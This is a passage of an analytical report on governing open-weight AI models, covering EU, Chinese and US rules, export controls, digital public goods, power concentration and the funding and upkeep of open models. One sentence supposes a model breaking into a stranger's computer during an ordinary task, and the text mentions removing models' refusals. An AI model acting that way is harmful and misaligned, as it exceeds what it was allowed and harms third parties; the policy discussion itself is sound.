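- give downstream developers the information they need
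- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open source models are exempt from the first two. For a model to qualify, its provider must publish the weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The exemption does not cover models that a provider charges for or otherwise makes money from. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use.

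Before the Act was final, Mozilla's *Openness and AI* argued for lighter duties because openness makes compliance easier for everyone else. Anyone with the weights, for example, can run the tests that a regulator wants. The argument is weaker for duties about training data, because the weights do not reveal what was in it. The Act sensibly keeps the duty to summarise that data, even for exempt models.

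A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, though guarding against theft achieves little once anyone can download the weights.

The computing power used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per active weight per training token. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model, uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). That is only a third of the threshold, although the model matched many of the best systems of its time.

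The rule for people who modify models has a similar weakness. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This spares the makers of thousands of small variants a lot of paperwork. But someone who removes a model's refusals would almost never count as a provider, because doing so takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A test based on how a modification affects the safeguards would reflect the danger better, although regulators would find it harder to apply than a numerical threshold.

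Under a separate rule, a company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, becomes that system's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

### China's Framework 3.0

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, calls for separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. It also treats the weaknesses of open and closed models more evenly than most Western documents do. It notes that people can remove an open model's safeguards, but also that the company alone sets the rules for a closed model's safeguards, which outsiders find hard to check and users cannot adjust.

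The framework is guidance, not law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators could still use it as a standard for judging companies, in an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). His interviewer pointed out that it also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. That could give Chinese authorities a way to act against users the developer cannot see, though it would not help with users in other countries.

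By 2025, official Chinese documents expressed growing concern about the abuse of open models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). But China's leaders also want open models to spread. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

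Companies make some of the decisions about release. DeepSeek, which publishes most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence, announced on 3 December 2026 that hosting a model and publishing its weights would require separate internal approvals. The main check therefore comes at the last point when DeepSeek can still withhold the weights, although DeepSeek itself decides whether the model passes.

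### American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The government could block a hosted model at any time, but it would have to block an open-weight model before release, because an order comes too late once the weights are published.

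The MONITOR Act deals with this most directly, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would seem to cover a model breaking into a stranger's computer while doing an ordinary task, but not a criminal deliberately using the model to break in. If someone had fine-tuned the model first, a court would also have to decide whose model it was.

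An earlier, broader Senate draft, reported in September, combined a power to block models with a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws, while the three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

Any requirement for approval could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In other fields, these protections typically include a quick decision and a right to go to court. They would also partly address the worry that officials might use safety as a pretext to favour particular companies.

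### What export controls can reach

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside the United States or abroad, access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

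Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain such a restriction while people could get similar abilities elsewhere. One could also say that the order worked, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Either way, it had an effect only because Anthropic still controlled the models and could switch them off, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public.

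Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. One possible target is unpublished weights. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. The US government could also try to stop an American company from publishing a model, which would raise the free-speech question again. It has no similar power over Z.ai or Moonshot AI, whose models worry US officials most.

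Chips are easier to control than weights. A model with 3 trillion weights takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte per weight and fits on one ordinary hard drive. But running it for many users takes racks of specialised processors that only a few companies make.

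## What makes an open model serve the public interest

The need for expensive chips gives governments some control over open-weight models, but it also limits who benefits from them. Even if a developer offers a model to everyone, most people may be unable to run it. Supporters describe open models as public goods, as a digital commons or as serving the public interest, and often use these descriptions together, but a model can fit one of them without fitting the others.

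### Public good, commons and public interest

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practically stop people from using it. Street lighting is both. A streaming service is non-rival, but its owner can shut out people who don't pay, which makes it a club good.

In a commons, the users of a resource make and enforce the rules that govern it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people had managed this way, some for centuries. Wikipedia is a digital example, because its volunteers write most of its rules.

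The public interest is an outcome in which people are better off and the gains and losses are distributed in a way they could accept as fair. A private company can help bring this about. A fishing village that manages its fishery as a commons, for example, can damage the public interest if it keeps out its poorest families.

The weights of a published model are close to a public good, because copying them costs almost nothing and the developer cannot recall them. But running the model uses processor capacity that is then unavailable to others, and the processor's owner can turn away anyone who doesn't pay. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) therefore class the most capable open-weight models as impure public goods or club goods. They compare these models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers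 must hire a private guide to find anything.

How close an open model comes to being a pure public good depends heavily on the cost of the hardware needed to run it. A model small enough for an ordinary phone comes very close, while most people can use a model with trillions of weights only through a paid service, even though the file is free. Neither is a commons unless its users also have a role in governance, and neither necessarily serves the public interest.

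### The digital public goods standard

The Digital Public Goods Alliance uses the term "public good" in its own way. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT founded the alliance in 2019 to promote open technology for development. It certifies software, data, content and AI systems that meet nine requirements:

- relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030
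- an approved open licence
- clear ownership
- open alternatives to any closed component that the product depends on
- documentation
- a way to extract data that does not identify people
- compliance with privacy and other laws
- use of open standards and good practice
- a design that anticipates and prevents harm.

The list combines openness with a purpose and some safeguards, both of which the definitions of open source AI leave out. But none of the nine requirements concerns the cost of running the product, so a model that needs a data centre could meet them all.

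Training data caused the most difficulty. In the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, an expert group asked developers to share as much data as possible, but accepted samples, synthetic data or supervised access from those who could not publish everything. In 2025, the alliance adopted a stricter rule requiring open training data.

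In 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed only three AI systems among its 243 certified products. The alliance reviews each certification after a year.

### The 2026 assessment

The Asian Development Bank commissioned a study of why so few AI systems qualified as digital public goods and what should change. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues at United Nations University published it in June 2026 as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. They held a workshop of 25 people at UN headquarters and reviewed the literature, then interviewed 21 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and surveyed 37.

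The survey asked people to rate ten possible features of an AI digital public good from 1 to 5. They rated access without interference by third parties highest, at an average of 4.70, and being free of charge lowest, at 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI rated free use at 4.46, compared with 3.79 elsewhere. This makes economic sense, since a fee matters more to a ministry with a small budget. But judging by the averages, only about 13 of the 37 respondents came from less prepared countries.

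Stinckwich and colleagues also found that people who rated "open-source" highly tended to rate "beneficial for the public" slightly lower. The researchers read this as a sign that maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial outcomes. The survey cannot support that conclusion, because it measured what people considered important, not what open systems had done. Also, with 37 answers, two unrelated ratings would show a correlation of at least 0.2 in one direction or the other about one time in four by chance.

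The interviews are more useful because they show where informed people disagree. Of the 20 interviewees who discussed whether AI needed its own definition of a digital public good, nine said yes, four said no and seven wanted to extend the existing definition. Experts from developing countries mostly wanted the UN to set minimum rules that each country could adapt, since writing rules from scratch is expensive. Those from richer countries preferred to start with local experiments and turn the lessons into international standards.

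Several interviewees feared a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone uses a shared system and nobody contributes to it. Maintainers' time and the money for running a model can run out, although downloading the model doesn't use it up the way overfishing depletes fish stocks.

In several of the ten recommendations, Stinckwich and colleagues call for better evidence. They want anyone offering a system for public services to document its known limits, test it in the local language and explain how people can complain. Each certified system would also come with a map showing who is responsible for its data, updates, incidents and remedies. They would use the Model Openness Framework to describe degrees of openness, and would accept supervised access to sensitive data if the arrangement set out its legal basis, who could use the data, who would share the benefits and who would answer for misuse.

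The alliance disagreed with this last part. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) replied that a system either is or isn't a digital public good, and that a looser data rule would gradually weaken the standard's other requirements. They accepted that some useful systems trained on sensitive data would not meet the standard, and said the alliance was reviewing the rule.

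The two positions are partly compatible, because the alliance could publish a graded description of every system and still certify only those above a threshold. They conflict over cases like a diagnostic model trained on patient records, which cannot qualify under the alliance's rule even if it demonstrably saves lives in poor countries. A rule that accepted supervised access would let it qualify, but someone would have to check that the supervision was real. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's earlier discussion paper, *Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, preferred public verification to developers' own declarations but left that work for later. Until someone does it, the strict rule has the advantage that outsiders can check for themselves whether a model complies.

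### Conditions that no developer can meet alone

Other proposals focus less on the model than on the institutions around it. *The Openness Imperative* (Tiwari, 2024) sets out conditions that draw on Mozilla's idea of "public AI", meaning AI projects that produce public goods, involve the public and benefit it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of concentrated power in technology, published the chapter as advice to European governments.

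Tiwari wants openness to be real in practice as well as in law. Developers should call a model open source only if it meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, and governments should help people get the computing power and data to use it. Publicly funded projects should give affected communities a say in which problems to tackle, and the law should require audits and impact assessments. Tiwari also wants the benefits to reach the public, through conditions on subsidies and enforcement of competition law against the largest companies.

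Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* (2026) lists similar criteria: transparent governance, public accountability, fair access to the core components and a focus on public purposes. The German project reframe[Tech] turns such criteria into a scale from fully private to fully public, so that officials can see what would make a project more public.

Tiwari's conditions make more sense as a test of a public AI policy than of a single model, because some of them only governments can meet. A university can publish its data and consult the people it affects, but it cannot enforce competition law. If a model had to meet every condition, no release could serve the public interest until governments had reformed the market, which seems too strict for a free model that already helps a clinic.

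### Evidence for the promised benefits

Advocates claim that openness brings outside scrutiny, better research, wider use and a fairer distribution of power. The evidence for these benefits varies a good deal.

Outside scrutiny has clearly helped to correct a training dataset. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. They found links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that had compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version the next year. The discovery depended on open data rather than open weights, and nobody outside a company could have made the same check on a secret dataset. However, the correction did not change models that developers had already trained on the old version.

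Releasing only a model's weights still helps auditors. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers who test a closed model through its developer's service often cannot tell which version they are testing, and that the developer can cut off their access. Researchers with a copy of the weights avoid both problems. They can observe what the model does but often cannot find out why, because the explanation may lie in data that the developer has kept private.

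Research has also benefited from open models, and the best examples come from unusually complete releases. Smith and colleagues cite Boltz-1, an MIT laboratory's model for predicting the structure of biological molecules. Its makers published everything, including the training data, and it matched the performance of the best models of its time. The size of the benefit is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the research on open models would have happened anyway through supervised access.

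Estimates of how much open models are used vary by source. In August 2026, open-weight models accounted for more than half of the traffic at the cloud company Vercel. According to Mozilla's broader figures, which appear in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, open models account for 20% of usage, measured in tokens, but only 4% of revenue.

Open models' low share of revenue is partly a benefit, because it includes money that users did not have to spend. If open models handle 20% of tokens for 4% of the money, and closed models handle 80% for 96%, open models earn about a sixth as much per token (4/20 = 0.2, against 96/80 = 1.2), although the gap may also reflect easier tasks. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites an earlier estimate that open models cost six times less to deploy, yet closed models had 80% of usage. Price is evidently not the main obstacle for many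 customers, who may want better results, technical support or a service that works immediately.

None of these figures measures how many people a model helps, so a model that advertisers use to write a billion product descriptions would look more beneficial than one that translates for a few thousand refugees.

### Can open models entrench large companies?

The best-known argument that openness does little to spread power comes from Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature. They accept that openness can make AI more transparent and let people reuse and extend it. Their argument about power runs roughly as follows:

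1. Building and running large AI systems takes data, labour, software frameworks and computing power.
2. A few companies control most of these, along with the main routes to customers.
3. Publishing a model does not transfer any of them.
4. A company that publishes a model or framework can gain from it, because outsiders improve it for free, learn its tools and build products that suit its systems.
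5. Openness alone therefore leaves the concentration of power in place, and companies can use it to increase their power.

PyTorch is an example of the fourth step. Meta developed this free framework, which most AI researchers now use. Smith and colleagues argue that whoever controls such a framework can influence which designs and working methods become standard. (Widder co-wrote their paper, so it is not independent confirmation.) Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022, which limits its formal control, but the company still benefits when new recruits already know its tools.

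Tan and colleagues describe a newer way for large companies to benefit from open source work. Many open source volunteers now write software with closed coding assistants, and the cheapest subscriptions often require the company's own program. As volunteers correct the assistant, explain what they want and accept or reject its work, they give the company valuable examples of expert judgement. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future* similarly argues that, without public investment, open code and data become free raw material for the largest companies.

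In an interview that the AI Now Institute published in February 2026, Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, argued that open source AI does not challenge the concentration of infrastructure. But she also listed practical uses for it, and Signal itself uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them before posting. The model runs on the phone, so it doesn't send the photographs to a cloud company. Her argument is about large models and applies only weakly to a small one like this.

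One reply is that power over users differs from power over development. A hospital with a copy of a model's weights cannot train a successor, but it can change hosting companies or keep the old version when the developer raises prices. The developer therefore loses some power over the hospital. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) accordingly treats the power of leading companies and the opportunities for users as things to weigh against each other.

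Power in AI has spread since 2024, but mostly from some large companies to others, and Nvidia sells chips to many of them. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies that compete with the American leaders, and their low prices threaten the profits of closed developers. People worried about dependence on three American companies can call this shift progress, but those who wanted more public control can fairly say that the public still has very little.

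The evidence supports the claim that openness alone does not end the concentration of power. The stronger claim, that openness makes concentration worse, is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with a world in which the same companies had published nothing. In that world, universities would not have PyTorch and customers would have fewer alternatives. The argument is better read as a case for adding competition law and public infrastructure to openness than for closing models.

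### Teaching a model Finnish

BLOOM, BigScience's multilingual model, was not trained to handle Finnish, which has between 5 and 6 million speakers. *FinGPT* (Luukkonen et al., 2023) describes how researchers adapted BLOOM to the language. Each stage of the adaptation required something beyond the downloaded model.

Researchers adapting BigScience's BLOOM model to Finnish first had to collect enough Finnish text from websites, news, social media and electronic books. They then continued BLOOM's pre-training on a mixture of this text and the model's original training data. Including the original data helps to stop a model from losing what it already knows. If BigScience had published only the weights, the researchers would have had to guess what that data contained.

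Training the model required a supercomputer, and Finland hosts LUMI, one of the largest in Europe. The researchers also built a set of Finnish test tasks to evaluate the model, because a model can write fluent sentences in a language and still misinterpret questions in it.

The adapted model had 176 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 352 gigabytes, so running the model would need at least five data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A Finnish school could download the model for free but would have no way to run it. The same researchers also trained smaller models from scratch, with up to 13 billion weights, which are far easier to run.

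BLOOM's licence let them do all this, although its use restrictions mean it does not count as open source. The data, the supercomputer and a team of Finnish-speaking specialists mattered more for meaningful access than the open-source label.

Few small languages have these advantages. Tan and colleagues note that separate projects for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and other European languages spread public resources too thinly for any of them to build a leading model. European projects have therefore moved towards shared multilingual models. Sharing saves computing power but gives the speakers of each language less influence over the models.

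A Cambodian official told Stinckwich and colleagues that AI without Khmer would be useless to people there. Khmer has many millions of speakers, so a company might eventually support it for profit. Another interviewee mentioned Pacific island languages with a few thousand speakers and "basically no market value". Even the text for the first stage may not exist in these languages, and the community would have to create it.

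### Who decides

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, shows how a community can build speech technology in its own language and stay in control. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech. It used the recordings to build speech recognition that is about 92% accurate, according to Nvidia, whose chips and free software it used.

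The project met its own goals, but it does not fully support either side's arguments. Openness helped because the broadcaster could adapt software that a large company had published. But the broadcaster depended on that company's hardware, and it kept control by declining to give its recordings to everyone. The arrangement is closer to the fisheries Ostrom studied than to open source, because its members decide who may use the resource and for what.

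BigScience tried to govern an open model collectively. More than 1,000 researchers joined, and working groups decided what data to use, how to test the model and which uses its licence should forbid. They finished the model, which was far from certain at the start. But the people who governed it were mostly researchers rather than its eventual users. The project was also planned as a one-year workshop, while a commons needs people who keep making decisions after the first release.

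Companies have also invited the public to advise them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the results and found it about as capable as a model trained on the company's own rules, and less biased on one standard test. The company later used one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. The public's proposals could evidently shape a working model, but Anthropic decided which ones to keep.

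Formal representation in governance can be equally weak. Stinckwich and colleagues discuss MOSIP, open source software for national identity systems that is certified as a digital public good. Its governance nominally includes many interests, but critics argue that it may lack the power to prevent harm by those who deploy the software. Survey respondents put citizens at the centre of good governance, though they were describing what they wanted, not a system they had seen work.

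Published weights cannot be recalled, but people can still govern the data that is not yet public, the next version, the official hosted service and any certification that others rely on. A community that wants lasting control should probably focus on these, and decide before training begins how its data may be used.

### Apertus and gpt-oss compared

Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus. It has the same permissive licence as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the two models are equally free in the narrow legal sense. The table applies the criteria to both. Some of the details for Apertus describe its first version, released in 2025.

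| Criterion | Apertus | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Public good in the economist's sense | The weights are; running the larger version is not | The same |
| Commons | No: public institutions decide | No: OpenAI decides |
| Open training data, as the alliance requires | Probably, though outsiders must get some of it from the original providers | No |
| Evidence about harm | Published evaluation code | Published misuse tests, with outside review |
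| Running it cheaply | The smaller version fits on a good laptop | The same |
| Languages | Training text in over 1,000 | Training text mostly in English |
| Influence for outsiders | Website owners could opt out of the training data | Outside reviewers advised on safety tests |

Apertus does better on training data, languages and influence for outsiders. A researcher can search its data, and a Swiss voter can at least complain to a public body about how it is run. The developers included Romansh, a Swiss language with some 60,000 speakers that a company would have little commercial reason to include. But certification would also require them to show that the model advances the development goals, and a general-purpose model does not advance them merely by being open.

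OpenAI's gpt-oss has better-documented tests than Apertus of what an attacker could do with it, and it may be the more useful choice for a programmer or an English-speaking clinic. If the clinic's patients get better care, gpt-oss has served the public interest, regardless of who built it. The clinic would still have no say in what OpenAI publishes next. A school that teaches in Romansh would be better off starting with Apertus. Judging which model has done more good overall would require knowing who uses each one and what those people would otherwise have done.

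## What it takes to keep open AI going: money, computing power and upkeep

A school that starts using Apertus today will probably want a better version in a year or two, and somebody will have to pay to train it. Volunteers can do much of the upkeep of open source software on their own laptops. Updating an open model takes far more money and equipment, and outsiders tend to lose interest in any one model within weeks.

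### Why a model is harder to maintain than a program

When a user of an open source program finds a fault, she can change a few lines of code, run the program's tests and send the change to the maintainers. They can see exactly what she altered and merge it with other people's changes. Everyone who updates the program then gets all the improvements.

Model weights are hard to improve piece by piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and developers usually can't identify which ones cause, say, mistakes in Finnish grammar. A contributor can fine-tune the model on better Finnish, but that produces a separate model. If someone else fine-tunes the original on arithmetic, a developer can merge the two models by combining their weights, but the result is hard to predict and may not keep both improvements. Among popular models on Hugging Face, merged ones fell from 3.8% of downloads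 in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

A published model also becomes outdated, although its file stays the same. It contains nothing about events after its training, newer models outperform it, and attackers find new ways around its safeguards. The developer can continue training it on recent text, which is cheaper than starting again, but a much better model usually needs a new training run.

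Computing centres measure training runs in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for one hour. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects. One developer put the training of Teuken-7B, a German model for European languages, at 800,000 GPU-hours, not counting experiments. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, training this fairly small model would cost $1.6 million.

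OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, is building fully open models. Tan and colleagues report in the 2026 version of their paper that it has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. At $2 per GPU-hour, this allocation would be worth over $20 million. It covers more than one model, but the figure excludes salaries and the cost of data collection.

Running the finished model also costs money. Every answer from a hosted model uses processor time, so a free service costs its host more as it becomes popular. A software library, by contrast, costs little to host however many people download it.

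The software and datasets around a model are easier to maintain than the model itself. Linåker and colleagues describe how the company SynthLabs added a fine-tuning method to EleutherAI's training software for its own use, then contributed the code back so that others could use it. Datasets can also outlast the model they were built for. Outside developers used a fine-tuning dataset from the Beijing Academy of AI to train over 130 models within three months of its release.

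### How long the attention lasts

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, examined public comments and proposed changes on 1,122,334 Hugging Face models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any. On average, activity on a model lasted about six weeks and involved two participants. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments fell steeply for about the first 50 days and then stayed low.

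The decline was strongest for the models with the most participants, whereas in software a large community usually helps a project last. Part of the difference may be statistical, since a downward trend is easier to detect among 200 commenters than among ten. But people were clearly moving to other models rather than ceasing to participate. Hugging Face had nearly nine times as many comments in the last three months of the study as in the first three. Users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers, moved almost as a group from one new release to the next.

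One of the main checks on whoever runs an open project is the threat that dissatisfied users will fork it, or start their own version. Choksi and colleagues argue that forking a model gives critics little leverage, because most users will have left for a newer model before those behind the fork can organise.

People may be using a model even if its comment page is quiet. A hospital could run one for years without posting anything, and EleutherAI's contributors mostly talk on Discord, a chat service. Counting updates to a model's files can also mislead. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) reports a mean gap between updates of 52.6 days but a median of 27 minutes, probably because some developers' programs upload a new file at every training step. Most models had few updates of any kind.

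One exception is Geneformer, a model that biologists use to study gene activity, which kept an active community. Its maintainer answered requests, and outsiders contributed substantial technical changes instead of the usual corrections to the documentation. Of the ten models with the most sustained participation, it was also the only one that Choksi and colleagues classed as open in both its training process and its permitted uses. One case cannot establish that openness kept people involved, and another possible explanation is that a specialised scientific model has fewer rivals.

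### Who publishes and who is downloaded

*Economies of Open Intelligence* analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 to find out whose models people use, counting one download per user per day. The table gives each type of publisher's share of downloads among the most popular models.

| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individuals | 16.5% | 38.7% |
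| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |

Many individuals publish adaptations of models that companies trained, so they have not taken over the expensive part of the work. Their share would shrink if these adaptations were credited to those companies. Universities and non-profits, which are the most likely to publish a model's data and methods, have hardly gained at all.

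A new kind of middleman repackages other people's models, and three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Much of their work is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that a large model fits on a smaller machine. This lets people without a data centre use open models, but they then depend on the repackager as well as the original developer.

Chinese publishers had 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American ones had 15.8%. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, a paper for a French research institute, Mozilla co-founder Baker (2026) gives a more recent Chinese share of 41%. The two Chinese figures may not be comparable, because the earlier study counted unaffiliated individuals and international groups separately, and together these had more than half of the downloads.

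The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users have moved to very large models, while the typical download is still small enough for a laptop. Many universities can afford to replace a model that small, so paying for successors is mostly a problem for large models.

It is also getting harder for someone else to take over when a developer stops maintaining a model. Models whose training data was disclosed and available made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022, but only about 39% in 2025.

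The study is a poor guide to how long people keep using a model. Automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses, so for most comparisons the researchers counted only downloads in a model's first year. This excludes later automated downloads, but also downloads by people who are still using the model after that year.

### Five ways to pay

| Source | Example | What it mostly provides | What could end it |
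|---|---|---|---|
| Company strategy | Meta's Llama | Staff, training and promotion | A new business plan |
| Philanthropy | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | Staff and research | Donors lose interest |
| State grants | scikit-learn | Developers' pay | The grant runs out or the government changes |
| Public computing centres | BLOOM | Time on a supercomputer | The allocation runs out |
| Pooled resources | OpenEuroLLM | Shared staff, data and machines | Members leave or disagree |

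Companies have paid for most of the strongest open models, and they can stop at any time. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last Llama release because Meta is turning to closed models. They also note that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding assistant, Qwen Code, in April 2026. Other companies, including Thinking Machines and Amazon, joined in the same year by publishing open-weight models. The supply of open models has therefore continued despite the loss of a major backer, but a business that built its products on Llama still has to move to another model family.

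Governments can also restrict access to models. Baker mentions a Reuters report from July 2026 that China might limit foreign access to its models. Such a limit could stop users in other countries from getting the next version. By contrast, the European Commission's June strategy aims to promote open source in public administration and critical infrastructure.

Philanthropy suits a laboratory that wants to publish everything, since it has no product to protect, but the laboratory's models may not find many users. In late January 2026, OLMo 3-7B had about 170,000 monthly downloads, compared with 6 million for Llama 3.1-8B. Much of OLMo's value lies in research that needs only a few hundred skilled users, but a donor who judges projects by popularity might conclude that it had failed.

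Public computing centres sometimes seek out developers to train models on their machines. BLOOM began after an administrator of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, invited Hugging Face to test the machine under heavy load. While building its Helios supercomputer, the Polish centre Cyfronet made a similar offer to SpeakLeash, a non-profit that builds Polish models. Such deals benefit both sides, but computing time does not cover salaries. Even with its many volunteers, BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, relied on between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees working on it full-time.

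The need for paid staff comes up repeatedly in the interviews. Masakhane, an African research community, hired a community manager because volunteers kept leaving when their jobs or lives changed. The National Library of Norway published its code for training speech-recognition models but had nobody to make it suitable for general use. The code's developer thought perhaps two to four people had built on it.

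Pooling resources spreads the cost and makes a project less dependent on one sponsor, but it takes a lot of coordination. OpenGPT-X, the project behind Teuken-7B, divided the work among ten German organisations by formal agreement. A developer at EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's committees had been an inefficient way to run a research project, but BigScience's contributors later took their code and experience to other laboratories, including Mistral and Cohere.

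### What France paid for in scikit-learn

scikit-learn is a free library of standard machine-learning methods, for tasks such as sorting emails into categories or predicting house prices. It runs on an ordinary computer and has had over 3.5 billion downloads, according to Smith and colleagues.

The scikit-learn library has received public money since 2010, alongside private funding. France's national AI strategy later provided €32 million to expand it and develop other open source tools for data science. *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024) reports that French officials hoped to widen the use of AI, make French research more competitive and reduce dependence on foreign technology. They left technical decisions to the maintainers and did not ask them to compete with PyTorch.

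The grant met resistance within the government. One official explained that open source is "a product that cannot be valued on the market" and that nobody can tell in advance whether it will succeed. Payment was also slow. scikit-learn could wait because it had other income, but a similar delay might have ended a project with only one funder.

The case is good evidence that a state can support open source without taking it over. It is weaker evidence about large models, because improvements to a software library build on earlier ones and cost almost nothing to distribute, while a large model is expensive to train and soon needs replacing. At €2 per GPU-hour, the whole grant would rent 16 million GPU-hours, which is not much more than OpenEuroLLM's allocation.

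### The argument for public AI

Tan and colleagues think open models need public institutions to keep them available. Hosting, further training, tools and regular updates cost money every month. Companies can withdraw their funding, and volunteers cannot replace it. Tan and colleagues therefore want public funding to cover hosting, fine-tuning and data as well as the original training run, and they want institutions answerable to the public to be in charge.

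Some shared computing power for open AI already exists. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, pools donated computing power from several countries to offer free use of public models, and is the main host of Apertus. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project, lets researchers examine the internals of open-weight models on shared machines, so universities don't need their own clusters to do this research.

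The best evidence that public supercomputers can produce popular models is CLAP, which the German non-profit LAION trained on them. CLAP links sounds to written descriptions and had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026. But it is a specialised model, so its success is weak evidence that a public project could compete with the best chatbots. The writers also have a stake in the answer, since Tan works for the Public AI Network and a co-author receives funding through OpenEuroLLM.

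Tan and colleagues respond to concerns about cost by arguing that governments already spend heavily on AI products and could attach better conditions to that money. This is persuasive for hosting, where a ministry would be paying somebody anyway. But attaching conditions to existing spending does not raise the money needed to train a leading model, and Baker calls how to finance such training in the public interest an open question. Adopting an existing open model is much cheaper, but Baker points out that the adopter does not learn how to maintain or replace it. Free public hosting could also subsidise private companies, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and similar firms would benefit.

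Publicly funded models can be out of date by the time they are released. In 2021, the researchers behind OpenGPT-X applied for funding to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. Their model, Teuken-7B, appeared in late 2024, more than a year after GPT-4. Tan and colleagues describe the quality of OpenEuroLLM's models so far as unremarkable compared with the leading open model families. They defend public projects in general by citing GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, but none of these had a competitor releasing a better version every few months. Speed matters less for hosting, datasets and tests. A public host can switch to whichever open model is best at the time, and a good collection of Polish text will still be useful in five years.

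A government that pays for a model could press its developers to make it avoid embarrassing subjects, or cut the funding after an election. Tan and colleagues suggest sharing control among several countries, and cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a public institution that resists political capture. France's restraint over scikit-learn is also encouraging, though more ministers would care about what a national chatbot tells voters than about what a statistics library does. Publishing the data and training code would help outsiders detect interference.

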